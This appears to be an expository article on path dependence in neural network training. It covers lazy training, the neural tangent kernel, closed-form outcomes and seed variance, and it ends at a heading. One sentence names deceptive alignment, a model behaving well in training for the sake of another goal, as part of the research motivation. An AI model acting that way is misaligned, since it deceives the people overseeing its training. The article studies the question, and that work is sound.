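# Lazy training and infinite-width limits as models of low path dependence

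## What path dependence means, and why solvable limits of training bear on it

Path dependence, in machine learning, is the sensitivity of a trained neural network's behaviour to details of its training, such as the random starting weights, the order of the data, and any early change to the procedure that was later reversed. When path dependence is low, the training recipe determines the result, but when it is high, two runs of nearly the same recipe can produce networks that act differently on new inputs. No usable formula gives the outcome of training for practical networks, so their path dependence cannot be calculated from one. Such formulas exist for certain idealized networks with infinitely wide layers. The best known describes lazy training, in which the network stays close to a linear approximation around its starting weights, and which is often used as the ideal case of low path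 dependence.

### Weights, seeds and the learned function

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Write f(x; θ) for its output on input x when the weights have the values θ. In a network with one hidden layer, each of m neurons takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function σ, and the output is a weighted sum of the results:

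f(x; θ) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise.

Training starts with initialization: the program draws the first weights, θ₀, at random. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the network does on the training examples, for instance by the average squared difference between its outputs and the correct ones. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps, each of which moves the weights against the slope:

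θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. A single number, the random seed, initializes the generator that produces all the random draws. Changing the seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data.

Two runs with different seeds almost never end at the same weights, but different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged, so a hidden layer of 500 neurons has 500! equivalent orderings. It is therefore more informative to compare the learned functions, meaning the maps from inputs to outputs, than the weights.

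### Why the data do not settle the function

Two networks can fit the same training data perfectly and still compute different functions. For example, suppose a curve g passes through training points at x₁, …, xₙ. Then g(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) also passes through them for any number c, because the added term is zero at every training point. Curves with different values of c agree on all the training data and disagree everywhere else. Similarly, a network with far more weights than it needs to fit its examples can usually fit them with many different functions. *Lecture 6* of an MIT course on deep learning (Isola, 2024) distinguishes the loss on the training examples, which training minimizes, from the loss on new data, which the aim is to make small. The training loss cannot be used to rank functions that all bring it to zero.

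Something else must therefore select among them. Quintin Pope's *QAPR 4: Inductive biases* (2022), a roundup of sixteen papers on the subject, uses "inductive biases" for whatever inclines a training process towards some kinds of model over others. Part of the bias comes from the architecture. Networks tend to fit their data with relatively simple functions, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on findings that trace this tendency to the ReLU, and identifies tasks on which it is harmful. Another part comes from the optimizer. Pope reports work in which gradient descent's finite step size, even without randomness, steers training towards flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights change the loss little. *Position: Deep Learning Is Not so Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes "soft" inductive biases, which favour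 some functions without ruling out any.

Such a bias can be strong. One paper in Pope's roundup describes networks that learned a simple linear feature, which sorted the data imperfectly, and then memorized the exceptions, although a slightly more complex feature would have sorted the training data without error. Pope looked for a late switch to the better feature and found none after 2.5 million steps.

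Such a bias might be a fixed ranking of functions, so that training ends at the highest-ranked one that fits the training data. Or it might depend on the path training takes, with whatever the network happens to learn first preventing it from learning the alternatives. Path dependence is meant to distinguish these cases.

### The definition and what it bundles

The definition of path dependence current in AI alignment comes from Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger's forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022). They define it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details and dynamics of its training, and are most interested in how the model generalizes, including on inputs unlike its training data. They split the idea into eight properties, which the table restates as questions about a training process. In the table, a "circuit" is a part of the network that carries out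 an identifiable piece of the computation.

| Property | Question | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across runs | How much do final networks differ when only the seed differs? | Chance variation |
| Sensitivity to the set-up | Do two labs with the same broad approach, but different implementation details, get similar networks? | Small differences of recipe |
| Distinct clusters | Do the differences fall into a few separate types or spread along a continuum? | The form the variation takes |
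| Stability of clusters | Does a small nudge to the weights decay, while a large one tips the run into another type for good? | Lasting effects of a disturbance |
| Predictive power of the half-trained network | Can one tell from it how the final network will turn out? | Continuity over time |
| Sensitivity to early interventions | Does a little adversarial training or human feedback early on alter the final network? | Lasting effects of a disturbance |
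| Survival of circuits | Do circuits learned early last to the end? | A mechanism for such effects |
| Closed-form inductive bias | Can one tell which of two solutions is likelier by inspecting them, without replaying the training? | How one can predict the outcome |

At the path-dependent extreme, early circuits differ from run to run and are never deleted, so the final network depends on which circuits formed early. At the opposite extreme, training often destroys and replaces circuits, and every run produces much the same result. Hebbar and Hubinger suggest mechanisms for both. An early feature can favour path dependence by lowering the loss, which removes the gradient that would have built a competing feature. A change like grokking, in which a network that fitted its training data long ago suddenly starts to generalize, works against path dependence if it wipes out the earlier circuits.

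According to the post, high path dependence would make a safety check on a half-trained model informative about the final one and make early interventions powerful, but it would also mean that two labs following the same plan could get models with different safety properties. Low path dependence would let researchers reason about training more simply, as a prior over functions that the data then update. Part of the motivation for the question is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training for the sake of some other goal.

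Hebbar and Hubinger "hypothesize without proof" that the eight properties are correlated, and they guess that there is a "general factor of path dependence" across tasks and architectures. They also point out a weakness in their single scale. It assumes that when the half-trained network predicts the final one well, a different run predicts it badly, and vice versa. They leave open whether this is true.

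There is reason to doubt that a single scale can describe path dependence. In the comments, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda brought up induction heads, a mechanism in language models that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. They form suddenly, at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes and architectures. Nanda counted this as evidence against path dependence. But if a structure forms on the same schedule in every run and then survives, one could predict the final network well both from other runs and from the half-trained network, a combination that the single scale cannot represent.

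Another commenter, Robert Kirk, doubted that one answer could hold for all of machine learning. He argued that some training processes are clearly path dependent, citing reinforcement learning, where results often vary considerably with the seed. Hubinger agreed that the answer probably varies by process and added that developers could therefore choose how path dependent their training is. Kirk also noted that one clear disagreement between two runs is enough to establish path dependence, while establishing its absence would require showing that two networks with different weights are equivalent on practically all inputs, which nobody can check for a large model.

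### Seed dependence and history dependence

For most purposes, the list reduces to two kinds of sensitivity. Seed dependence is variation between runs that differ only in random initialization or random data order. History dependence is variation in the final function caused by what happened earlier in training, such as a deliberate ordering of the data, a learning-rate schedule, or an intervention that has since ended. A difference in recipe that lasts to the end of the run, such as a different data set, creates a different training problem, so it counts as neither.

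Kirk (2023), in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, uses "path dependence" to mean that different seeds and initializations affect the final performance and behaviour. *Speculation on path dependance in large language models* (2023) includes both the random initial weights and the order of learning in its definition.

The update rule above shows how the two kinds are related. The next weights depend only on the present ones, so with a fixed data set and plain gradient descent, the first 100 steps can affect the rest of the run only through θ₁₀₀. (Optimizers that keep running averages of past gradients also carry those averages forward.) An early intervention therefore has the same effect on the rest of the run as starting from different weights. The seed also determines the starting weights, but these are drawn from the distribution set by the initialization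 rule, and an intervention can lead to weights that this distribution would practically never produce. In that case, agreement among seeds is no evidence about what the intervention would do.

Conversely, if random batches late in training determine which of two outcomes occurs, runs will differ by seed even though no effect of an early intervention remains.

A small demonstration in the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's post makes the point concrete. It began with a bet. One commenter wrote that he would bet heavily on there being basically no path dependence in most current architectures, since the replicability of training results was already strong evidence. A second commenter took the other side and pointed to an interactive website that trains a two-layer ReLU network, 500 neurons wide, to separate two classes of points. The site lets the user add an L1 penalty, a term proportional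 to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes them towards zero. The commenter compared three runs:

- With no penalty, the network settled on one decision boundary, the line where its answer changes from one class to the other.
- With the penalty on throughout, it settled on a different boundary.
- With the penalty on for about 100 steps and then off, it reached a boundary that was still in place at least 5,000 steps later.

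The first and third runs had the same loss function for all but those 100 steps, so they should have ended alike if later training erased the effects of earlier training. The early penalty still affected the outcome, even though the second commenter thought this was the most favourable setting possible for path independence, with simple data, a very wide network and exact gradients instead of noisy batches.

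This is weak evidence because it comes from one toy problem, shown in pictures, and training beyond 5,000 steps might change the result. It also doesn't measure how often ordinary runs with different seeds agree. The commenter supplied that half of the argument as a hypothetical. If all but one in 10¹⁵ random initializations led to the same end state, every replication anyone runs would succeed. Yet selecting the exception would take only about 50 bits, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵, and an intervention as simple as 100 steps of L1 penalty may well supply them.

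The first commenter accepted all of this but would not call it path dependence. He replied that someone who sets out to push a network into a different end state can very probably do so, but that the path makes basically no difference across the runs the training process actually generates. Both commenters had the same picture of training in mind, and their claims are compatible, since the first was denying seed dependence and the second was asserting history dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger's list supports the second commenter's use of the term, because it includes sensitivity to early interventions. Seed dependence is still the right quantity for anyone who wants to know whether repeating a recipe will repeat its result.

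Another comment in the same thread describes a limit of this picture. Its writer expected the path dependence that matters for safety to arise mainly where a model's behaviour influences its own later training data, as in reinforcement learning. The data set is not fixed in that setting, so earlier training can affect later training through the data as well as through the weights.

### Why a calculable outcome helps

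The last property in the table, a closed-form inductive bias, is the most amenable to mathematical analysis. Hebbar and Hubinger give the example of a rule that predicts the network will learn whichever of two candidate circuits has fewer components. They contrast this with a theory that must work out what the network learns in the first tenth of training, then what it learns in the next tenth given the first, and so on to the end. They regard the need for such stages as a sign of path dependence.

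The outcome of training can depend on the starting weights even when a formula gives it exactly, as a model with two weights shows. Suppose gradient descent trains f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on a single example with input (1, 1) and correct output 2. Each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference d = w₁ − w₂ never changes, while the sum w₁ + w₂ goes to 2. Training therefore ends at w₁ = 1 + d/2 and w₂ = 1 − d/2. Starting from (0, 0), the weights end at (1, 1). Starting from (1, 0), they end at (1.5, 0.5). Both models fit the example exactly, but on the new input (1, 0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 1.5.

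Earlier training affects the final weights in the same way. Suppose the weights start again at (0, 0), but the model trains first on another example, with input (1, 0) and output 1. Only w₁ changes, and it goes to 1. Training on the original example alone then takes the weights to (1.5, 0.5), and further training on that example will not move them to (1, 1).

The outcome here can be calculated exactly, but it still depends on both seed and history. In the formula, both affect the outcome only through d. The initial sum of the weights makes no difference, and neither does the learning rate, provided it is small enough for training to converge. Experiments on large networks can rarely separate the factors that matter from those that do not this clearly, because researchers can vary only a few details at a time and test only a few inputs.

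An infinite-width limit offers something similar for a real architecture. It is the behaviour a network approaches as the number of neurons per layer grows without bound, under a stated rule for scaling the weights and learning rates. In the lazy version, training can be calculated because the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how far a training step on one input moves the output on another, stays fixed. Pope values this kernel as a way to compute a network's inductive biases directly, near a given setting of the weights. He also expects that many biases of actual networks come from interactions between architecture, training process and data that lie far outside the fixed-kernel limit. The limit is still useful as a test case. If runs of a finite network disagree where the formula allows only one answer, the cause must be among the things the limit leaves out, such as the finite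 number of neurons or the movement of the kernel during training, which an experimenter can vary one by one.

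## How the tangent kernel fixes the outcome of lazy training

Path dependence concerns the learned function, so to calculate the outcome of training we have to convert gradient descent's update rule for the weights into a rule for the outputs. This is easiest for gradient flow, an idealization in which the steps are so small that the weights move continuously.

### From weights to outputs

Take n training examples with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and correct outputs y₁, …, yₙ, and use the squared loss:

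L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Under gradient flow, the weights move against the slope of this loss. If the learning rate is absorbed into the unit of time, then

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

Here ∇f(xᵢ) lists the derivatives of the output on xᵢ with respect to each weight. Each example pushes the weights in the direction that changes its own output fastest, in proportion to its current error.

Now take any input x, whether or not it is in the training set. By the chain rule, its output changes at the rate df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Substituting the expression for dθ/dt gives

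df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when the same weights influence the outputs on x and x′ in the same direction, and zero when a training step on one input does not change the output on the other. For all the training inputs together, the equation is df/dt = −K(f − y), where f and y are lists of n numbers and K is an n × n matrix.

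For example, in the two-weight model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from the previous section, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input itself, so K(x, x′) = x · x′. The training input (1, 1) has kernel value 2 with itself and 1 with the new input (1, 0), so the output on (1, 0) always moves half as far as the output on the training example. This ratio gives the earlier predictions, 1 for a start at (0, 0) and 1.5 for a start at (1, 0), without tracking the weights.

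Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to study training in the space of functions. The loss of a neural network has a complicated shape as a function of the weights, with many saddle points, but the squared loss is a simple bowl as a function of the outputs. The kernel converts the slope of this bowl, which is defined only at the training inputs, into a direction of change for the output on every input.

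The equation holds exactly for any network trained with gradient flow on squared loss, but in general it cannot be solved. The gradients depend on the weights, so K changes as the weights move, and its later values depend on the path so far. In the two-weight model, K is constant because the model is linear in its weights. Real networks are not linear in their weights, so treating their kernel as constant requires a further argument.

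### Why the kernel is the same for every seed

Consider again a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, this time with a factor of 1/√m in front:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x)

Suppose the initial weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The initial output is then 1/√m times a sum of m terms with random signs. The sum grows like √m, so the factor 1/√m keeps the output about the same size at any width. In practice, programmers usually shrink the initial weights instead. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, show that the two conventions give the same training if the learning rates are rescaled to match.

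Differentiating with respect to every weight gives the kernel of this network:

K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σⱼ [σ(wⱼ · x)σ(wⱼ · x′) + aⱼ² σ′(wⱼ · x)σ′(wⱼ · x′)(x · x′)]

The product of σ's comes from the output weights aⱼ, and the product of derivatives σ′ comes from the input weights wⱼ. The expression is an average over m independently drawn neurons. Different seeds give different neurons, but by the law of large numbers the average approaches the same value as m grows.

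For the ReLU, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, write out the limit explicitly. For two inputs of length 1 with an angle φ between them, and weights drawn as above, it comes to

K(x, x′) = [2(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ] / 2π

No random quantity remains in the formula, which gives a kernel of 1 for identical inputs, about 0.47 for inputs 60° apart, 0.16 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite inputs.

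Jacot and colleagues proved that, for fully connected networks of any depth, the kernel at initialization converges to a fixed function as the layers widen. This function depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. It can be computed layer by layer, because each added layer multiplies the previous kernel by a factor for how strongly signals pass back through the new layer, then adds a term for that layer's own weights.

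### Why the kernel stays the same during training

Jacot and colleagues also proved that, in the same limit, the kernel keeps this value throughout training. This is more surprising, because the weights must move for the network to learn. The kernel stays fixed because of how the sizes of the various changes depend on the width. The table gives these sizes for the one-hidden-layer network when training changes the outputs by an amount of order one.

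| Quantity | Order of magnitude | For m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the output with respect to one weight | 1/√m | 0.01 |
| Distance one weight moves | 1/√m | 0.01 |
| Change in output, to first order | m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1 | 1 |
| Correction to the output from curvature | m × (1/√m) × (1/√m)² = 1/√m | 0.01 |
| Change in the kernel | at most 1/√m | 0.01 |

A weight moves in proportion to its derivative, which explains the second row. The third row is the derivative times the distance moved, summed over m neurons. Each neuron contributes only 1/m, but the contributions all push the output the same way, because gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. If their signs were random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the output would change by only about 1/√m.

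The curvature correction depends on the square of the distance the parameters move, so it is smaller than the first-order change by a factor of √m. The kernel is an average over neurons, each of which has changed by about 1/√m, so the kernel also changes by at most about 1/√m. In a wide enough network, the outputs therefore change as much as needed to fit the data, while the kernel hardly changes.

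Jacot and colleagues call it "somewhat counterintuitive" that each hidden neuron's activity stays almost the same during training, since the usual view is that hidden layers learn good representations of the data. The hidden layers still contribute to learning in this limit, through many tiny adjustments.

Experiments on finite networks show the same pattern. Jacot and colleagues computed the kernel of a depth-4 network at two widths, using ten random initializations for each, before and after 200 steps of training. At width 500, the kernel varied visibly between initializations and grew during training. At width 10,000, it varied less and stayed almost fixed. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. As the width m increased, the relative change in the first and last layers' weights fell as 1/√m, as in the table.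 The change in the kernel fell faster than the bound requires, at close to 1/m.

### The linearized network

If the gradients do not change during training, the network behaves like its linearization, the straight-line approximation around the initial weights θ₀:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f₀ is the function the network computes before training, and ∇f₀ is its gradient at that point. The approximation is linear in the weights but usually not in the input, because ∇f₀(x) can depend on x in a complicated way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, compares training such a model to ordinary linear regression, except that the regression runs on the gradient ∇f₀(x) instead of the raw input.

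The width a network needs to train lazily, staying close to this linearization, depends on the task. Lee and colleagues proved that the gap between the network's outputs and its linearization's is of order 1/√m. They also trained a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer, and its linearization, on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The linearization's outputs on individual images stayed close to the network's. The gap shrank as they widened their networks and grew as they added training data, so a width that is enough for 128 examples may be too small for a much larger set.

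### Solving the equation

When K is constant, the outputs follow a linear differential equation that has an exact solution. If X is the list of training inputs, Y is the list of correct outputs, and r = f(X) − Y is the list of current errors, then dr/dt = −K(X, X) r.

Each of the n eigenvectors of the matrix K(X, X) is a pattern of error across the training examples that the matrix only rescales. If Kv = λv, the part of the error along v decays as e^(−λt), independently of the rest. Training therefore removes the patterns with large eigenvalues first.

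These speeds can differ greatly. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the kernel's three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue was nearly constant across the images, so training corrects the average level of the output about 42 times as fast as it learns the first real distinction between digits. They also chose a target that differed from the initial function only by a multiple of the second pattern. In theory, the function should then move to the target in a straight line. They tested widths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and wider networks strayed less from the line.

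To get the output on a new input x, one adds up the pushes that it receives from the training errors as they decay:

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−K(X, X)t)) (Y − f₀(X))

Here I is the identity matrix and K(x, X) is the list of kernel values between x and the training inputs. The random initial function f₀ still appears in this expression, and the next section deals with its effects. If f₀ is zero everywhere, training ends at

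f_∞(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

There are several ways to make the initial function zero or close to it. Chizat and colleagues give every hidden neuron a twin with the same input weights and the opposite output weight, so that their contributions cancel exactly at the start. The equivalence proof in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) uses a small multiplier to make the initial output negligible. The paper also gives an explicit bound on how wide the layers must be for the kernel to be close to its limiting value, instead of relying on the infinite limit alone.

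### Which function training selects

The formula shows how training selects one function from all those that fit the data, a question raised in the previous section. Lazy training moves the weights only along the gradients ∇f₀(xᵢ) at the training examples. If another change of weights in the linearized model also fits the data, the difference between the two changes leaves every training output the same, so it is perpendicular to all of these gradients. By Pythagoras's theorem, adding this difference to the change made by training can only increase the total length. Training therefore finds the shortest change of weights that fits the data.

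If the norm of a function is defined as the length of the shortest weight change that produces it from the zero function, lazy training ends at the smallest-norm function that fits the data. Jacot and colleagues describe this end point in statistical terms, as the solution of kernel ridge regression in the limit of zero penalty. Kernel ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the norm.

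This is an example of a fixed ranking of functions. The kernel determines the norm of every function before training begins, and the data then rule out the functions that do not fit. The ranking is also a closed-form inductive bias in Hebbar and Hubinger's sense, in which functions are compared by their norms.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two training inputs, with correct outputs 1 and 0, and one new input x. The kernel values are

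K(X, X) = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], K(x, X) = (0.8, 0.2), Y = (1, 0)

In the ReLU formula above, these values correspond to inputs of length 1. The two training inputs are roughly 57° apart, and the new input is about 30° from the first and 85° from the second.

The eigenvectors of K(X, X) are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.5, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5. One describes errors that the two examples share, and the other describes errors of opposite sign. The target (1, 0) is half of each, so from a zero initial function the training outputs are

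f_t(x₁) = ½(1 − e^(−1.5t)) + ½(1 − e^(−0.5t))

f_t(x₂) = ½(1 − e^(−1.5t)) − ½(1 − e^(−0.5t))

The inverse of K(X, X) is [[1.333, −0.667], [−0.667, 1.333]]. Multiplying K(x, X) by this inverse gives the prediction weights (0.933, −0.267) for the new input. Throughout training, the output on the new input is therefore 0.933 times the output on x₁ minus 0.267 times the output on x₂.

| Time | Output on x₁ (target 1) | Output on x₂ (target 0) | Output on the new input |
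|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.192 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.791 | 0.159 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.959 | 0.041 | 0.884 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.933 |

The output on x₂ starts at its correct value, rises to about 0.19 and then returns to it. Training on x₁ raises the output on x₂ because the two inputs have a kernel value of 0.5, and the network learns what they share faster than it learns how they differ.

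The final prediction is 0.933. Many other functions fit both training examples, including some that output 0 on the new input, but they have larger norms under the kernel. The function that training finds has a squared norm of Y·K(X, X)⁻¹Y = 1.33. If K(x, x) = 1, as it is for inputs of length 1, any function that fits the training data and outputs 0 on the new input has a squared norm of at least 4.17. For an output of 1, the minimum is 1.35, which is only slightly above 1.33.

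### Output scale, and not width as such, makes training lazy

Chizat and colleagues argue that the scale of the model's output causes lazy training, and that width matters only because certain scaling rules raise this scale as the network gets wider.

A model with a single weight, f(w) = α(w² − 1), shows the effect. It starts at w = 1, where the output is zero, and is trained towards an output of 1, which it reaches when w² = 1 + 1/α. The kernel is the squared derivative, 4α²w², so it grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α during training. With α = 1 the kernel doubles and the linear approximation is poor, but with α = 100 the kernel grows by only 1 per cent. A large output scale α therefore makes training lazy even in a model with only one weight.

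The same reasoning works for any differentiable model. Let Df stand for the size of the first derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and D²f for the size of the second derivatives. To remove an initial error of size e, the weights must move a distance of about e/Df. Over that distance, the first derivatives change by about D²f × e/Df. As a fraction of their original size, this is

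κ = e × D²f / (Df)²

Training is lazy when κ is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the output by α while keeping the initial error fixed increases both kinds of derivative by a factor of α, so κ falls as 1/α. Chizat and colleagues proved that if a model's initial output is zero, then over any fixed training time, the distance its weights move and the gap between its outputs and those of its linearization both shrink in proportion to 1/α. They assume only that the derivatives of the model and of the loss vary in a controlled way.

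In networks with one hidden layer, whether widening makes training lazy depends on the factor in front of the sum over neurons. With a factor of 1/√m, κ goes to zero as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. If the factor is 1/m, κ need not go to zero, as the table's calculation shows. Each neuron's influence on the output is then only 1/m, so m neurons can change the output by an order-one amount only if each moves by an order-one amount. The 1/m factor leads to the mean-field limit, the one-hidden-layer case of the maximal update parametrization (µP), in which the network learns features even at infinite width.

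Chizat and colleagues tested this by training a "student" network on the outputs of a "teacher" network with three hidden neurons. They varied the size τ of the student's initial weights, which acts as an output scale because multiplying all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network by τ multiplies its output by τ². The twin construction kept the student's initial output at zero.

The experiment used two dimensions, 20 student neurons and 15 training points, so the path of every neuron could be drawn. When τ was small, the neurons travelled a long way and lined up with the three directions of the teacher's neurons. When τ was large, the neurons barely moved. The training loss came close to zero in both cases, so the same architecture, at the same width and on the same data, reached two different kinds of solution.

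The solutions also differed in quality. With inputs in 100 dimensions, 50 student neurons and 1,000 training points, the test error rose with τ and then levelled off at exactly the error of the linearized model. Chizat and colleagues also varied the width while holding the size of the initial weights fixed. Wider networks generalized poorly under the 1/√m rule, but their test error stayed fairly close to zero under the 1/m rule.

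Simon and colleagues reproduced the two-dimensional experiment with 200 student neurons, this time varying an explicit output multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grew and clustered around the teacher's directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved, even though the loss fell.

These experiments show that the lazy formula can accurately predict the outcome of training even when that outcome is bad. They also show that architecture and initialization determine the kernel only if "initialization" includes the scale of the weights and how that scale changes with width. The output scale is part of the recipe, so a difference in results between two output scales is neither seed dependence nor history dependence.

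### The conditions

The closed-form solution requires a squared loss, small steps, a positive-definite kernel matrix and a training time that does not grow with the width.

A squared loss makes the equation for the errors linear. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the network assigns a higher probability to the correct class. Lee and colleagues found that linearization can still describe such training, but the equation no longer has this simple solution. Some outputs keep growing without limit, because no finite output makes the probability exactly 1. If the network and its linearization have already diverged when this growth begins, the gap between them becomes much larger late in training.

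The step size matters because real training takes discrete steps. With learning rate η, each step multiplies the error pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, whereas in continuous time the pattern decays smoothly as e^(−λt). The theorem of Lee and colleagues requires η to be less than 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. This bound is 1 in the worked example. At a rate above 1.33, the shared error in that example would grow with every step and the linearized model would diverge.

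Positive definiteness means that every eigenvalue of K(X, X) is above zero. If one were zero, training could never remove the corresponding pattern of error, and the inverse in the formula would not exist. This happens, for example, when a data set contains the same input twice with different correct outputs. Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel is positive definite for distinct inputs of equal length if the network has at least one hidden layer and its nonlinearity is not a polynomial.

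This guarantee has little practical value in very deep networks. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau proved in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that, as depth increases, the kernel tends towards one that takes the same value for every pair of distinct inputs, apart from differences due to the inputs' lengths. With such a kernel, a training step on one example changes the outputs on all other inputs in the same way, so the network learns nothing that helps it tell new inputs apart. The kernel approaches this limit at a rate that depends on the variance of the initial weights, and does so most slowly at a critical setting called the edge of chaos.

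Hayou and colleagues compared linearized training with ordinary stochastic gradient descent on handwritten digits. Both worked at depth 3, but at depth 30 they worked only from the critical initialization. At depth 300, with every initialization, linearized training did no better than guessing, while ordinary training still succeeded from the critical initialization. The network that learned at depth 300 must therefore have left the lazy regime.

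The condition on training time is needed because small weight movements accumulate. Each weight moves by roughly the total error over the run divided by √m. If the errors persisted and the run grew longer in proportion to √m, the weights could move by an order-one amount and change the kernel. Jacot and colleagues therefore proved their theorem for a fixed training time, with the total error bounded and the layers widening one after another. For squared loss with a positive-definite kernel, the errors decay exponentially, so their total stays finite however long training lasts. This allowed Lee and colleagues to extend the result to all times, with all the hidden layers widening together.

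Even when all these conditions hold, many of the proofs show only that the network matches the formula at each input separately. This does not guarantee that their average errors over all possible inputs match, because a few inputs where convergence is slow could dominate the average. *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* (2023) reports that most earlier work on the generalization of wide networks assumed this further step without proof, and proves it for two-layer ReLU networks.

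## Which parts of a run's history still affect a lazy network

In the lazy limit, the architecture, the data and the particular weights a run starts from determine what the network learns. For ordinary networks, the distribution those weights are drawn from is not enough to determine it, so runs with different seeds can learn different functions. History dependence needs a separate check because the closed-form solution describes one uninterrupted run on one data set, while real training often changes its data, loss or optimizer along the way.

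### The initial function stays random

The kernel of a very wide network is the same for every seed, but the initial output varies with the seed. With the factor of 1/√m, that output is about the same size at any width, and by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as the width grows.

The initial function f₀ therefore differs from seed to seed even at infinite width, and it appears in the end point of training:

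f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

Let b stand for the prediction weights K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹, which were (0.933, −0.267) in the worked example. Rearranging gives

f_∞(x) = b·Y + [f₀(x) − b·f₀(X)]

The first term is the prediction if the initial function were zero. The bracket is the remainder, which is the initial output on x minus the prediction obtained by applying the same weights to the initial outputs on the training examples. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) proves a decomposition of this kind for any fixed kernel. It also shows that if the initial functions average to zero across seeds, the remainder adds a separate term to the expected error on new data.

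Suppose one seed in the worked example gives initial outputs of 0.3 and −0.2 on the two training inputs and 0.4 on the new input. Applying the weights b to the two training outputs gives 0.333, so the remainder is 0.067 and the final prediction is 1.000 instead of 0.933. A seed with the same initial outputs on the training inputs but −0.4 on the new one would give a final prediction of 0.200, even though both networks fit the training data exactly.

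The remainder is zero at the training inputs. If an input's kernel value with every training example is zero, its prediction weights are also zero, and the network's output there stays at its initial value.

### How far seeds spread

Lee and colleagues worked out the distribution of the trained function across seeds. It is a Gaussian process, meaning a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean is the zero-start prediction b·Y. Its variance also depends on a second kernel P, the prior kernel, where P(x, x′) is the average of f₀(x)f₀(x′) over seeds:

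variance at x = P(x, x) − 2b·P(X, x) + b·P(X, X)b

The formula is simplest when only the output layer trains and the hidden layers keep their initial weights. The tangent kernel K is then equal to P, and the variance becomes

K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x)

With the kernel values of the worked example and K(x, x) = 1, the variance is 0.307, which gives a standard deviation of 0.55. If outputs above 0.5 are assigned to one class and outputs below 0.5 to another, about 22 per cent of seeds will classify the new input differently from the rest. Widening the network further does not reduce this disagreement.

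When all the weights train, K and P differ. The one-hidden-layer ReLU network of the previous section has an initial output variance of 0.5 on inputs of length 1, and the standard deviation at the new input is about 0.30.

Training only the output layer also has an exact Bayesian interpretation. The trained networks have the same distribution as initial functions that already fit the training data, so training can be treated as updating a prior over functions. Hebbar and Hubinger hoped for this simplification under low path dependence, but here it describes the spread of outcomes across seeds, not a single outcome. When every layer trains, the distribution is still Gaussian, but Lee and colleagues show that it is generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

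They checked the predicted spread by training 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, on 128 examples. They compared the networks' outputs at points on a line between two training inputs. The mean and spread of these outputs followed the formulas throughout training. The Bayesian prediction was similar but visibly different.

Yang and Hu (2020) point out in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that, in the limit, the function evolves deterministically once f₀ and the sequence of training examples are fixed. The random initial weights therefore affect the function only through f₀.

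### Removing the initial function

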